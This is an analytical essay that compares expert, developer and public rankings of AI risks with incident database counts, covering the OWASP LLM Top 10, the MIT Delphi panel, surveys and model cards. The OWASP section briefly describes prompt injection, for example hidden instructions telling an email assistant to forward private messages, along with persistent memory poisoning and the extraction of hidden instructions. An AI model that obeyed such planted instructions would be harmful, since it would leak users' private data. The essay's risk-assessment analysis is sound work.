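The three concerns with the lowest importance scores have the most incidents, and the three with the highest scores have few. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

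To calculate it, we rank the concerns on each measure, with 1 for the highest. Data management and malicious use tie for fourth and fifth place in importance, so each gets 4.5. We then take the difference between each concern's two ranks (d) and square it.

| Concern | Importance rank | Incident rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | 1 | 5 | −4 | 16 |
| Data leakage | 2 | 7 | −5 | 25 |
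| Pre-training data | 3 | 8 | −5 | 25 |
| Data management | 4.5 | 6 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| Malicious use | 4.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Unreliable model | 6 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| Harmful output | 7 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| Irresponsible use | 8 | 3 | 5 | 25 |
| **Sum** | | | | **143.5** |

With n = 8 concerns, the formula gives:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 143.5) / (8 × 63) = 1 − 861/504 = −0.71

Adjusting for the tie changes the correlation only to −0.72. Randomly shuffled ranks would produce a correlation at least this far from zero, in either direction, about 6% of the time. The pattern is probably not due to chance, but eight data points are too few to rule that out.

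### Why the developers may still be right

The ranking is weak evidence that developers worry about the wrong things, because the importance scores hardly differ. The highest and lowest are 0.35 points apart, a gap that would result from about 30 of the 86 respondents answering one step higher. At least 78% of respondents rated every concern "very important" or "extremely important", and 87% did so for an unreliable model, which ranks only sixth. A rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps, so it makes a mild preference look like a reversal.

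The respondents also rated how important it was to mitigate each risk, not how frequent it was, so some may have given higher marks to risks that a developer can control. A developer can inspect a fine-tuning dataset, but has much less control over how customers behave.

The interviews give the opposite result. Ranking the concerns by how many interviewees raised them gives squared differences from the incident ranks that add up to 41, and a correlation of 1 − 246/504, or +0.51. Harmful output, which 13 of the 16 interviewees raised, has the second-highest number of incidents. A researcher who had stopped after the interviews could have reported that developers' worries match the incidents fairly well. Differences in how the interviewees and survey respondents were recruited may explain part of the change, as may the difference between mentioning a problem and rating its importance.

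Another difficulty is that the list mixes causes with effects. If a company fine-tunes a model on biased records and the model then sends a customer an offensive reply, the data fault and the reply are two stages of the same failure. The researchers could mark such an incident with both concerns, and they assigned 1,350 marks to the 874 incidents, or about 1.5 each. But they could mark the data fault only if somebody had revealed it, and a journalist who sees an offensive reply rarely has access to the training data. Gao and colleagues give this as the reason data failures are so rare in the database.

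The result depends heavily on causes that reporters seldom see. If investigators found bad fine-tuning data behind another 220 incidents, half the number the researchers marked as reliability failures, fine-tuning data would rise from fifth place to second, with 286 incidents, and the correlation would weaken from −0.71 to −0.32. The other counts would stay the same, since an incident can carry several marks. Nobody knows whether the true number of additional incidents is anywhere near 220.

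The incidents also involve a different mix of software from the respondents' projects. About 71% of the survey respondents described language applications and 15% described computer vision, which interprets images. In the database, vision accounts for 43% of incidents and language for 38%. Systems whose failure could kill someone or cause serious damage make up 20% of the incidents but 9% of the respondents' projects. A typical reliability incident is a self-driving car running a red light, which someone building a text summariser has good reason to worry less about.

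Gao and colleagues conclude, more narrowly, that developers pay too little attention to misuse. The incident counts are weak evidence for this, for the reasons above, but the researchers also asked about developers' practices. On a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (a critical task), respondents scored 3.24 for repeatedly improving their models and systems to address bad model behaviour, and 2.98 for doing so to address misuse. The difference is modest but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004). Even so, improving the model may be a less suitable remedy for misuse than other measures, such as watching for suspicious accounts.

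The study can't show which harms developers failed to think of, because the researchers sorted the incidents into the developers' own eight concerns. All eight had at least four incidents. Coverage and precision, counted by category, are therefore both 100%, more because of the method than because of the developers' foresight.

### Security specialists and the OWASP Top 10

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a list of the ten most important security risks in applications built on large language models. Companies use it to decide what to test and where to add safeguards. For the 2026 edition, about 29 practitioners scored 20 candidate risks for importance. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compared this vote with 6,639 public records. Of these, 6,297 came from three databases of software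 vulnerabilities and 342 from AIAAIC, a repository of AI incidents and controversies.

Three language models read each record and voted on which risk it belonged to. The models made many mistakes, so the researchers corrected the counts using the models' precision and coverage, estimated from records that a person had checked. For example, if the models file 100 records under a risk, 60% of them correctly (precision), and find only 30% of the records that belong there (coverage), the estimated count is 100 × 0.6 / 0.3, or 200. The actual calculation also uses the uncertainty in both rates to give a range of possible ranks for each risk.

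The researchers then calculated a weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and counts large differences in rank more heavily than small ones. It was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with both no agreement beyond chance and moderate agreement. The interval is wide partly because only 17 of the 20 risks could be compared and partly because the incident ranks are uncertain. The disclosure of sensitive information did rank near the top on both measures.

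The five largest disagreements are below, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Risk | Rank by experts | Rank by incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| Exploitation of MCP tools | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Weaponised use of language models | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

Only for prompt injection and misinformation do the two intervals not overlap at all, so these are the disagreements that most need explaining.

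In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, for example telling an email assistant to forward private messages. Lambros and Wilson suggest that successful attacks are rare in the records because the problem is widely known and companies defend against it. If so, prompt injection is a case of prevented harm, and the warnings partly explain the low count. But the study didn't compare defended systems with undefended ones, so it can't confirm this. Labelling errors are another possible cause. Attackers often make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions to write a better injection, and the language models that labelled the records had trouble telling the two apart. Only 31% of the records they filed under exposed instructions belonged there.

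Definitions mostly explain the result for misinformation. AIAAIC contains many deepfakes and AI-generated false stories, while the voters were thinking about software weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. A fake political video harms people even if the model that made it worked perfectly. Such a video also fits several of the 20 risks, including weaponised use and attacks that use images or sound to get past a safety filter. Weaponised use collected 863 records because its definition is broad enough to include synthetic media and disinformation.

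The remaining two risks are new. One is persistent memory poisoning, which means planting false information in what an AI assistant stores between conversations so that it acts on it later. The other involves the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools. Lambros and Wilson argue that the public records do not yet reflect either threat.

### How much the OWASP comparison can bear

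About 95% of the records are software vulnerability notices. Such a notice may describe a flaw that somebody fixed before it harmed anyone, which makes it a hazard rather than an incident. The comparison therefore mainly tests whether security specialists' views match the mix of reported flaws. That is useful to a security team, but a high rank "by incidents" doesn't necessarily mean that many people were harmed.

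The labels are also unreliable for some risks. The language models were right 93% of the time when they filed a record under prompt injection, but only 13% of the time when they filed one under weaknesses in the databases that some applications use to look up text. A low rate by itself should reduce the count for a risk, because if seven out of eight records don't belong there, the true count is smaller. Only records that the models missed can increase it, yet Lambros and Wilson say that low rates like this lead to large upward corrections.

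The classifier behind the incident ranking assigned every record to one of the 20 risks, but about 38% of the 1,200 records that a person reviewed belonged under none of them.

The figures for misinformation have especially little evidence behind them. Researchers directly checked the accuracy of 323 labels, all on security notices. For AIAAIC records, the model starts by assuming that half of the labels are correct. For 16 of the 20 risks, it also assumes that the classifier finds only about 1% of the AIAAIC records that belong under each risk. If both assumptions apply to misinformation, the simple formula counts every AIAAIC record filed under it as 0.5 / 0.01, or 50. Misinformation's second-place ranking could be right, but it should be tested under different assumptions.

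Despite the weak agreement, Lambros and Wilson call the expert ranking robust because labels from four "frontier" models would not have reordered it. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because it examines how incidents were labelled and can't show whether the voters judged the risks well. Three of the four models had also done the original labelling. The final ranking gives the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter, so better labels could have only a limited effect on it. In the official list of August 2026, prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure ranked highest and misinformation came seventh.

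Lambros co-leads the OWASP list and Wilson founded it, so both have an interest in its looking sound. One person, the project's author, reviewed all 1,200 records in the answer key. When he judged from the text alone, he disagreed with the models' majority 75% of the time, and he overruled it in 553 final decisions. A second reviewer might have produced a different key. But the researchers report all of this, publish the labels for others to check, and give weak agreement as their main result, which goes against Lambros and Wilson's interest in the list.

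### The MIT panel and the incident counts

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues appears easier to compare with incidents, because its 272 experts judged the same 24 types that the MIT AI Risk Initiative uses to sort the AIID. Each expert could choose up to three types that concerned them most as causes of harm between 2025 and 2030. If they had all picked three at random, about 12.5% of them would have chosen each type. The table compares their five most common choices with the older set of 988 classified incidents, then lists the four most frequent incident types outside the experts' top five.

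| Risk type | Experts who chose it | Incidents (of 988) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% | 6 |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% | 40 at most |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 22.1% | 84 |
| Loss of a shared reality | 21.6% | 4 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% | 8 at most |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Not in top five | 253 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Not in top five | 193 |
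| Unfair discrimination | Not in top five | 115 |
| False information | Not in top five | 105 |

The AI Incident Database lists counts for only the five most frequent types, but subtraction gives the others or an upper limit on them. For example, of the 283 incidents involving malicious actors, 193 are fraud and 84 are disinformation, which leaves 6 for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts' five main concerns account for at most 142 incidents (14%), while the four types at the bottom of the table account for 666 (67%).

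Part of this gap depends on the choice of database. RiskNet, another collection of AI incidents drawn from news, sorts them into the same types. *RiskNet* (2026) reports that weapons and cyberattacks make up 18.2% of its incidents, about 30 times their share in the older AIID set and second only to a lack of robustness, at 19.8%. In RiskNet, then, the experts' top concern is also one of the most common kinds of incident. The two collections agree closely on false information, at around 11%. Their difference on weapons and cyberattacks may come from the news sources, the period or the way each classifier treats borderline cases.

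The AIID can't settle the worry about power centralisation, which is one of the slow harms that its definition of an incident mostly excludes.

The experts' severity ratings are even harder to compare with a count of events, because the experts were rating how bad the harm from each type would be, not how many incidents there would be. If several kinds of harm were possible, they had to rate the most severe, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that hosts the data. For weapons and cyberattacks, they estimated a 21% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards. That is about 4.6% a year over the five years if the risk is the same each year, which is compatible with a past record of a few small incidents.

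Under the rating scale, harm can also count as catastrophic when no single incident is. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. They evidently meant total losses. One panellist argued that it would be hard to keep losses from biased decisions below $20 billion a year. At that rate, discrimination would reach the $100 billion threshold in five years through many unfair loans and rejected job applications, few of which would appear in an incident database.

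So the gap doesn't prove that the experts were wrong, but there are other reasons to suspect that their probabilities are too high. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each type of risk, and they rated only the types they knew well. People who specialise in a danger may be more worried about it than others. Many of the experts had also put themselves forward for the study. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which domain experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. In earlier forecasting tournaments, participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, although they were asked about disasters that kill 800 million people, not one million. The researchers also report that the panel's figures match those on forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but that standard is loose enough for 2% and 20% to count as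 a match.

The low ranking of fraud is harder to explain by severity or by a different horizon. The experts could vote for any harm they expected by 2030, large or small, and fraud was already common and growing. Some experts who were worried about fraud may have voted for another type of harm. One panellist warned that phishing and voice-cloning scams were multiplying, but listed the number for weapons and cyberattacks instead of the one for fraud. Others may have regarded fraud as familiar and manageable, or as a matter for the police and the banks. Those would be reasonable judgements about priorities, but the vote was still a poor predictor of which incidents would be most frequent.

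### When experts are ahead of the record

Expert rankings of new threats should differ from incident counts even if the experts are right. A security researcher can demonstrate an attack as soon as a product exists, but an incident appears in a database only after companies adopt the product, criminals learn the attack, and a victim notices and reports it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) dates only from late 2024, so incidents had had little time to accumulate by 2026. If experts ranked threats strictly by past incidents, their list would be of little use as a warning.

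Experts who are simply attracted to novelty would also produce this pattern. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that recent reading and the previous year's list may influence voters. A single comparison cannot show whether voters ranked memory poisoning fourth out of foresight or because of a run of alarming conference talks.

Researchers could test whether experts anticipate incidents or follow the news by taking a series of dated votes and measuring how well each agrees with incidents from the two years before it and, separately, from the two years after. Agreement should be higher with the later incidents if the experts anticipate them, and with the earlier ones if they are following the news. Both sets of incidents would have to come from the same sources and the same classifier, since switching from the AIID to RiskNet alone can multiply the share of cyberattacks by 30.

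The mix of incidents changes fast enough to test expert votes against later incidents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, fraud's share of incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share of robustness failures fell. A panel that ranked fraud above robustness failures in 2021 would have looked less mistaken each year. The Delphi votes from late 2025 and the OWASP vote of 2026 could both serve as starting points for such a test.

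Both the panel and the OWASP voters also had to judge old and new risks on the same scale, and OWASP then applied the same weights to nearly all of them. Weights that depend on how long a risk has existed would make more sense. An expert's judgement may be almost the only evidence about an attack on a feature introduced last year, but it adds little for a common problem such as fraud, whose frequency is already known from thousands of victims.

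## Surveys and workshops with the public

Members of the public know the classrooms, offices and homes where people use AI systems, though they rarely know how developers trained them. Researchers have tried to draw on that knowledge, mostly through online surveys. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States in August 2025, using a list of failures from their earlier review of 499 incidents.

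### Guessing what went wrong

The researchers wrote 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, adapting many from incident databases and others from stories people had told them. The scenarios cover 12 kinds of failure, such as false statements, biased training data and malicious use. Eight specialists in responsible AI checked whether each scenario illustrated the intended failure, and the researchers moved two scenarios to a different category as a result.

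Each participant saw one scenario. About half read only how someone was using the chatbot, for example a lawyer researching a client's divorce, and wrote down something that could go wrong and what it might lead to. The other half also read what went wrong (the lawyer copied the chatbot's text into court filings without checking it), rated how likely this was, and described a possible consequence.

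Participants who read only about the use had to think of a harm without being told the outcome. This is closer to prediction than comparing an expert ranking with incident counts, but it isn't a forecast, because some participants may have remembered the incidents from the news.

In this version, 27.8% of answers described poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% described false statements. Few mentioned malicious use or the way developers collect data. In Li and colleagues' review of incidents, malicious use accounted for 40% of cases and false statements for 11%. The two sets of percentages aren't comparable, so the difference doesn't show that the public worries about the wrong failures. Only two of the 24 scenarios concerned malicious use. A scenario about looking for a nut-free recipe, for example, gave participants little reason to mention blackmail. Most scenarios also asked participants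 to imagine that they were the user, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that people may not readily picture themselves as the culprit.

Comparing the answers with the outcome one scenario at a time is more informative. About 20 people read each version of each scenario. The table gives six examples. The number in brackets is how many participants named the most common harm.

| What participants read | Harm they named most often | Harm the researchers recorded |
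|---|---|---|
| A lawyer uses the chatbot for research in a divorce case | Legal trouble (12) | Legal trouble and loss of trust |
| A teacher uses it to comment on students' poems | Breach of ethics or norms (6) | Breach of ethics or norms, and lost productivity |
| A student researches a current event | Trouble at college (11) | Loss of copyright, after the chatbot reproduced a paywalled article |
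| A bored user looks up places to visit | Lost productivity (8) | Disclosure of a real person's contact details |
| A newspaper invites opinion pieces from personal experience | Loss of trust (9) | Too many AI-written submissions for the editors to handle |
| A school class writes stories with the chatbot | Loss of creativity (10) | False beliefs, after pupils generated conspiracy theories |

In at least nine of the 24 scenarios, none of the common answers matched the recorded harm. These include all three scenarios about how developers collect and use data and both about malicious use. The common answers did match in both scenarios about false statements and both about users who didn't check the chatbot's work.

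Some of the misses are doubtful. In a scenario about a newspaper writer who fakes a report of a train crash, the most common prediction among participants who read only that the newspaper allowed the chatbot was that people would come to believe false things. The researchers recorded the harm as "pollution of information ecosystem", which is nearly the same. They also listed a harm as common only if at least 20% of the group had named it, so a correct guess by three people out of 20 doesn't appear. Where it was unclear from the source incident what the harm was, they judged for themselves what was reasonably likely.

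By contrast, most participants who also read about the failure thought it likely, and they tended to give the highest ratings to failures in how people use AI. Everyone who read about students handing in AI-written essays called this very likely, but only one person said the same about a chatbot that answers in gibberish. So people can fail to think of a misuse and still find it plausible once somebody describes it. Whether organisers conclude that the public has a blind spot may therefore depend on whether they ask participants to think of harms themselves or give them a list.

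Li and colleagues think that people mainly notice the failures they experience themselves. That fits their sample, in which 93% used generative AI, because users can see a wrong answer but not the training data behind it. 85% of participants had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a national survey they cite. The 63 non-users mentioned data collection more often than users did, and one described generative AI as built on "the theft of intellectual properties". A sample with more non-users might therefore have foreseen more of the harms that this one missed.

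### Fourteen concerns and 36 incidents

Another study appears to show that people can foresee harms almost perfectly. In *What's Privacy Good for?*, Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025) asked 400 college and university students about AI that infers personal data, such as personality or disability, to predict who will drop out of a course or to choose whom to hire. The students rated how strongly they agreed that this could lead to each of 14 harms, including bias, manipulation and stress, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

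The lead author then searched the AI Incident Database for cases in education and employment, found 36, and marked each with every harm on the list that applied. At least one listed harm applied to 35 of the incidents (97%), and the other had too little information to classify.

However, the students hadn't named any of the harms. The researchers had taken all 14 from earlier literature, so the result is evidence that their list is broad, not that students can foresee incidents. Some of the labels, such as "violation of ethics" and "inaccurate decision", would fit a large share of all AI incidents. Suppose that each of 14 labels has a 20% chance of fitting a given incident, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fits is then:

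1 − 0.8¹⁴ = 1 − 0.044 = 0.956, or about 96%

In Gajavalli and colleagues' published results, the average label applies to roughly a fifth of the cases they name, so labels assigned at random at that rate would have covered nearly as many incidents.

The incidents also cover much more than the students were asked about. Several involve deepfakes, including a fake racist video that pupils made, which the researchers marked as harassment and defamation, among other things. A student who agreed that using personality data to predict dropouts could lead to harassment was not really predicting that pupils would fake a video.

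The students rated whether each harm could happen, not how often it would, so the study offers little evidence about the relative weight of the harms. Privacy was the most frequent label, with 12 incidents, many of them involving surveillance in schools, yet students mostly disagreed that data about motivation or problem-solving skills were inherently private. These findings can both be true, since a student may not mind an employer knowing that she is motivated and still object to a camera tracking her attention all day. The counts may also be unreliable, because the published table lists only about 20 different cases and so seems to leave out many of the 35.

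The study also can't show that the students' ratings predict later harms, because the incidents were already in the database when the survey was done. A fair test would use incidents reported after the survey, labelled by someone who hadn't seen the ratings.

### Letting people imagine the use as well

If the organisers choose the scenario or write the list of harms, participants can't raise a problem with a use the organisers never considered. *Particip-AI* avoided this by letting people choose the use. It described two fictional technologies to 295 Americans: "Tech-X", which resembled the chatbots of the time, and "Tech-X 10", a far more capable version five to ten years in the future. Participants listed tasks for both and picked the one they thought AI would change most. They then described what might happen if someone misused the system for that task and if it worked badly, including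 who would suffer and how severely. Finally, they considered what people would lose or gain if nobody developed it.

Many people chose medicine, education or research. They described different harms when thinking about misuse than when thinking about poor performance, as the shares of answers in this table show.

| Harm | Misuse | Poor performance |
|---|---|---|
| Social and psychological | 35.3% | 26.4% |
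| Economic | 32.5% | 33.6% |
| Safety and security | 21.7% | 7.8% |
| Physical | 16.9% | 29.8% |

Among the social and psychological harms of misuse, participants mentioned manipulation (12.9%), misinformation (12.5%) and mental harm (12.2%) about equally often. Human extinction came up in 5.8% of the misuse answers. Still, 83% of participants thought someone should develop the application they had chosen.

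These percentages are approximate. The researchers sorted about a quarter of the answers by hand and used GPT-4 for the rest, with only moderate to substantial agreement between the model and the human coders. The percentages also depend on which uses participants chose. Physical harm probably ranks high for poor performance partly because so many participants were thinking about medicine.

Scenario writing requires more detail from participants. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) had 119 people in the European Union each write a story of about 300 words on how generative AI could harm the news environment in five years' time. The participants were news consumers, content creators and technology developers, and each wrote about a main character from their own group. Each story needed a setting, characters with motives, and events that led to some harm. Before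 writing, participants read a short briefing on the technology's limits, including inaccuracy, missing attribution and bias, so any of these that appeared in the stories may have come from the briefing.

*My Future with My Chatbot* (2024) used the same approach with 106 Americans, who could write about either good or bad effects of personal chatbots and then explained why those effects mattered to them. The effects they imagined varied with their background and their attitude to AI. In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), a language model wrote the stories, which were set in the United States in 2029 and used to help judge what a regulation might change. This is cheaper than asking people, but the researchers told the model which type of harm to write about, so its stories could only illustrate known worries.

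Scoring such stories as forecasts would be a mistake. Kieslich and colleagues say they wanted plausible futures, not predictions, and they paid a bonus for the best 10% of stories, judged on whether they were creative, specific, believable and plausible. Specific stories are more useful for discussion but less likely to come true. A story with five independent details, each with a 50% chance of being right, has only about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of getting all five right, even if its central harm is quite likely.

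Someone could take only the central harm from each story and check whether it had occurred by the stated date. Nobody appears to have done this for the news stories or for the answers in *Particip-AI*. It is also mostly too early, because the news stories are set around 2028 and Tech-X 10 falls around then or later. An earlier exercise on deepfakes in the 2020 US election, which Kieslich and colleagues cite as a model, is old enough to check now.

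### Where lay people and experts differ

Lay people and AI researchers seem to disagree more about the benefits of AI than about its harms. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) compared their mid-2024 survey of 4,260 researchers from around the world with a 2023 survey of the British public by the UK's Office for National Statistics.

| | AI researchers | UK public |
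|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI can't have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |
| Three most common choices of harm | Disinformation, use of data without consent, cybercrime | The same three |
| Fourth choice | Less social interaction | Worse customer service |

The two groups' agreement on harms doesn't show that either group is right. Both chose from the same list and probably follow much of the same news. The researchers who answered may also not be typical, because only 7.6% of those invited responded.

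These three harms match the incident record better than the votes of risk specialists did. In the older set of 988 classified incidents from the AI Incident Database, the closest categories (disinformation, fraud, and privacy and security) make up 353 incidents, or 36%, compared with at most 14% for the five types that most concerned the MIT panel. The categories correspond only roughly, though, and the two groups answered different questions. The panel chose the risks that concerned it most up to 2030, while the British survey asked about effects on people's lives, a question that will draw answers closer to everyday incidents.

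The researchers' answers also changed with the format. In their own words, 3,718 of them described the one thing that worried them most. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* includes the full table of answers. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 0.9% named fraud, although the same people had put cybercrime among their top three when choosing from a list. Some who were thinking of fraud probably wrote about malicious use in general. Karanam notes that few respondents gave specific examples of misuse. This makes their worries almost impossible to refute, since any crime involving AI would seem to confirm them.

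People who specialise in AI risk evidently worry about different things from people who do AI research. Power concentration was the main worry of 3.9% of the researchers surveyed, whereas 23.5% of the MIT panel put the closely related risk of power centralisation among their top three. Panel members had up to three votes and the researchers only one, but that can't explain a sixfold difference. A study that compares "experts" with the public could therefore get quite different results depending on which group it recruits.

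*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, 2024) compared how 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts judged 71 statements about what AI might do. The experts thought the developments more probable, less risky and more beneficial, and they gave risk less weight relative to benefit when forming an overall opinion. Part of the gap is therefore a difference in values, which counting incidents cannot settle. In principle, though, someone could check which of the 71 developments happened and whether the experts' higher probability estimates were more accurate.

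### Harm that people say they have experienced

Surveys can also ask people what harms they have already experienced, without relying on the press or database editors. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* describes a November 2024 survey of this kind, which used a panel recruited by random sampling. It covered 3,513 UK residents, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). The Institute of Translation and Interpreting's *What does the public really think about AI?* (2025) reports that two thirds said they had experienced harms from AI such as false information, financial fraud and deepfakes.

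Two thirds of British adults is more than 35 million people, while the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents worldwide in mid-2026. The numbers measure different things, since one incident can affect many people and someone who has seen a deepfake hasn't necessarily suffered from it. But a gap this large suggests that incident databases are close to useless for estimating how many people encounter common harms.

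Victims of AI harm often can't tell whether AI was involved, which weakens their reports of it. News reports share this weakness to a lesser degree. Help Net Security's *9 out of 10 people can no longer distinguish real from AI-generated* (2026) describes a 2026 survey of 1,500 adults in five countries. Half said they had encountered an AI-driven scam in the past year, and 85% said they could no longer tell what was real from what was AI-generated. If so, many of them can't know whether the scam they encountered used AI. The survey also comes from Malwarebytes, which sells protection against scams.

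Survey questions about scams in general don't require people to recognise AI, but they can't show how much of the harm AI caused. In AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily*, 24% of American adults said a scammer had tricked them into giving personal information and 17% said they had lost money. Among the victims, 58% told their bank or card company, 28% told local or state authorities, and 15% told federal law enforcement. Checking a worry about fraud against police reports would therefore miss most cases, and counting only those that journalists had also covered could miss more.

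In 2023 the British public's most commonly chosen fears were disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime. By late 2024, British people were reporting experiences of false information, fraud and deepfakes. The two lists match fairly well and, unusually, the fears were recorded first. But this is weak evidence that fears predict harms, because the surveys questioned different people, some of the experiences may date from before 2023, and false information and online fraud were already familiar problems by then.

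Data use is the main exception, and fears about it are hard to confirm or refute. In February 2026, 71% of American adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure* (2026). Asking people about their experiences will tend to confirm fears of fraud more readily than fears about data, even if both are equally justified, because people know when they receive a fraudulent call but usually don't know when their photos end up in a training set.

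Surveys can also measure exposure. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about one in ten American adults use chatbots for emotional support. Researchers could estimate a rate of harm among these users by adding a follow-up question on whether the chatbot had made matters worse.

### Do affected groups see what experts miss?

Many researchers recommend consulting the people a system will affect, arguing that these people will foresee problems that experts overlook. Kieslich and colleagues argue that lay people can show how a technology would affect everyday life, and cite research in which expert foresight was prone to bias.

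*Particip-AI* offers some support for this argument. Participants raised distrust of institutions, which was missing from a taxonomy written by experts, and described several other harms in more detail than the taxonomy did. The paper also notes that academics and regulators had largely overlooked psychological harm, one of the participants' most common concerns. Reports of chatbot-linked delusions rose in 2025, so the public may have been ahead of both groups on this subject. However, the category of mental harm was broad enough to include a language learner who loses confidence because the software keeps misunderstanding her, so possibly few or none of the participants had delusions in mind.

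Worse customer service is a better example of a harm that people notice because they experience it themselves. Unlike AI researchers, the British public ranked it fourth. Journalists seldom report on customers who couldn't reach a human, so we can't tell from the incident databases whether this worry was correct.

Experts, however, seem to have recognized AI's environmental costs before the public did. They were already discussing these costs when *Particip-AI* appeared in 2024, but the study's participants rarely mentioned them. By August 2025, 11.6% of Li and colleagues' participants brought up the environment when explaining their opinion of AI's impact. The researchers suggest that media coverage may have raised awareness. The two surveys asked different questions, but the public seems to have learned of the problem from the news. Lay people also tend to miss harms that start with a developer's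 decisions, such as the use of someone's work as training data, even when those harms affect them.

Most of these studies surveyed a cross-section of people with internet access instead of the groups affected, which is a more basic problem. Almost none of the people surveyed had any particular connection with the system. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) deliberately included people with low incomes or few digital skills and people from Black and Asian backgrounds, whom surveys often under-represent. But it asked for their attitudes and experiences, not for predictions to compare with an expert's.

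The students in the privacy study came closest to being an affected group, since universities and employers do use software to assess them. But they could only rate the researchers' 14 harms, so they couldn't add any that the experts had missed. Their answers show that people within an affected group can disagree. When AI judged motivation to predict dropouts, non-white students on average agreed that the judgement could be unreliable (0.20) and white students disagreed (−0.26). In hiring, the pattern was reversed (−0.33 for non-white students and 0.08 for white students). Gajavalli and colleagues adjusted for making hundreds of such comparisons, but some of the differences may still be due to chance. If the reversal is real, an organiser can't assume that a group with more to fear from discrimination will always be more worried.

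To test the claim properly, an organiser would ask affected people and experts about the same system before its release, and then record which harms occurred. Suppose 8 kinds of harm occur in the housing office from the earlier example. Experts had named 4 of them, and tenants had named 2 more, which raised coverage from 50% to 75%. But a second panel of experts would probably also have named something new. If that panel had added 1 harm, only half of the improvement would come from asking tenants in particular, and the rest would come from asking more people. None of the surveys described here compared affected people with a second panel of experts.

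## Written risk warnings by developers, researchers and companies

Outside surveys, AI developers publish warnings alongside their models, researchers publish lists of AI risks, and companies listed on American stock exchanges describe the risks to their business every year. These documents are dated, so readers can often check whether a warning came before the harm. But the harms they mention depend partly on each document's purpose, such as telling users what a model can't do or protecting a company from lawsuits.

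### Model cards, research frameworks and incidents

A model card is a short document in which a developer describes what an AI model does, how well it performs and what could go wrong with it. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared the risks in model cards with those in research frameworks and with recorded incidents. In July 2024 they downloaded 461,181 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They found that 64,116 of the cards had a section on risks, limitations, misuse or something similar. They used a language model to pick out each risk and sort it into one of the 7 domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The model's labels matched human labels for 84% of a sample of 50 risks.

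The study took researchers' worries from the repository itself, which then contained 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. It took harms from the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) as of January 2025, and the language model sorted these in the same way.

| Domain | Developers (model cards) | Researchers (frameworks) | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 40% for both domains | 27% |
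| System safety, failures and limitations | 37% | (included above) | 24% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human–computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

(The 40% is what remains after subtracting the other five domains.)

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers' two main concerns are relevant because they account for about half of all incidents. They also conclude that researchers' interest in socioeconomic harm is forward-looking, and that both groups overlook malicious use and misinformation.

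Overall, developers and framework authors are about equally far from matching how incidents are distributed across domains. To match the incidents, developers would have to move about 30% of their attention to other domains, because they give discrimination 17 percentage points more than its share of incidents and system failures 13 points more. Framework authors would have to move at least 23%, mostly away from socioeconomic harm.

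All of this measures agreement, not prediction, because most of the harms probably happened before Rao and colleagues collected the cards.

### Copied warnings

Few of the 64,116 risk sections contain a warning that the developer wrote.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Model cards | 461,181 |
| Cards with a section on risk | 64,116 |
| Cards whose section names an actual risk | 9,668 |
| Distinct risk sections, counting copies once | 2,672 |

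In 52,983 cards, the developer had left in place the default template, which includes a prompt for information about risks. Developers named a risk in only about 2% of all the cards. Those cards contain 37,401 mentions of risks, but about 90% of the mentions are repeats. When Rao and colleagues kept one card from each set of duplicates, 3,588 distinct mentions remained.

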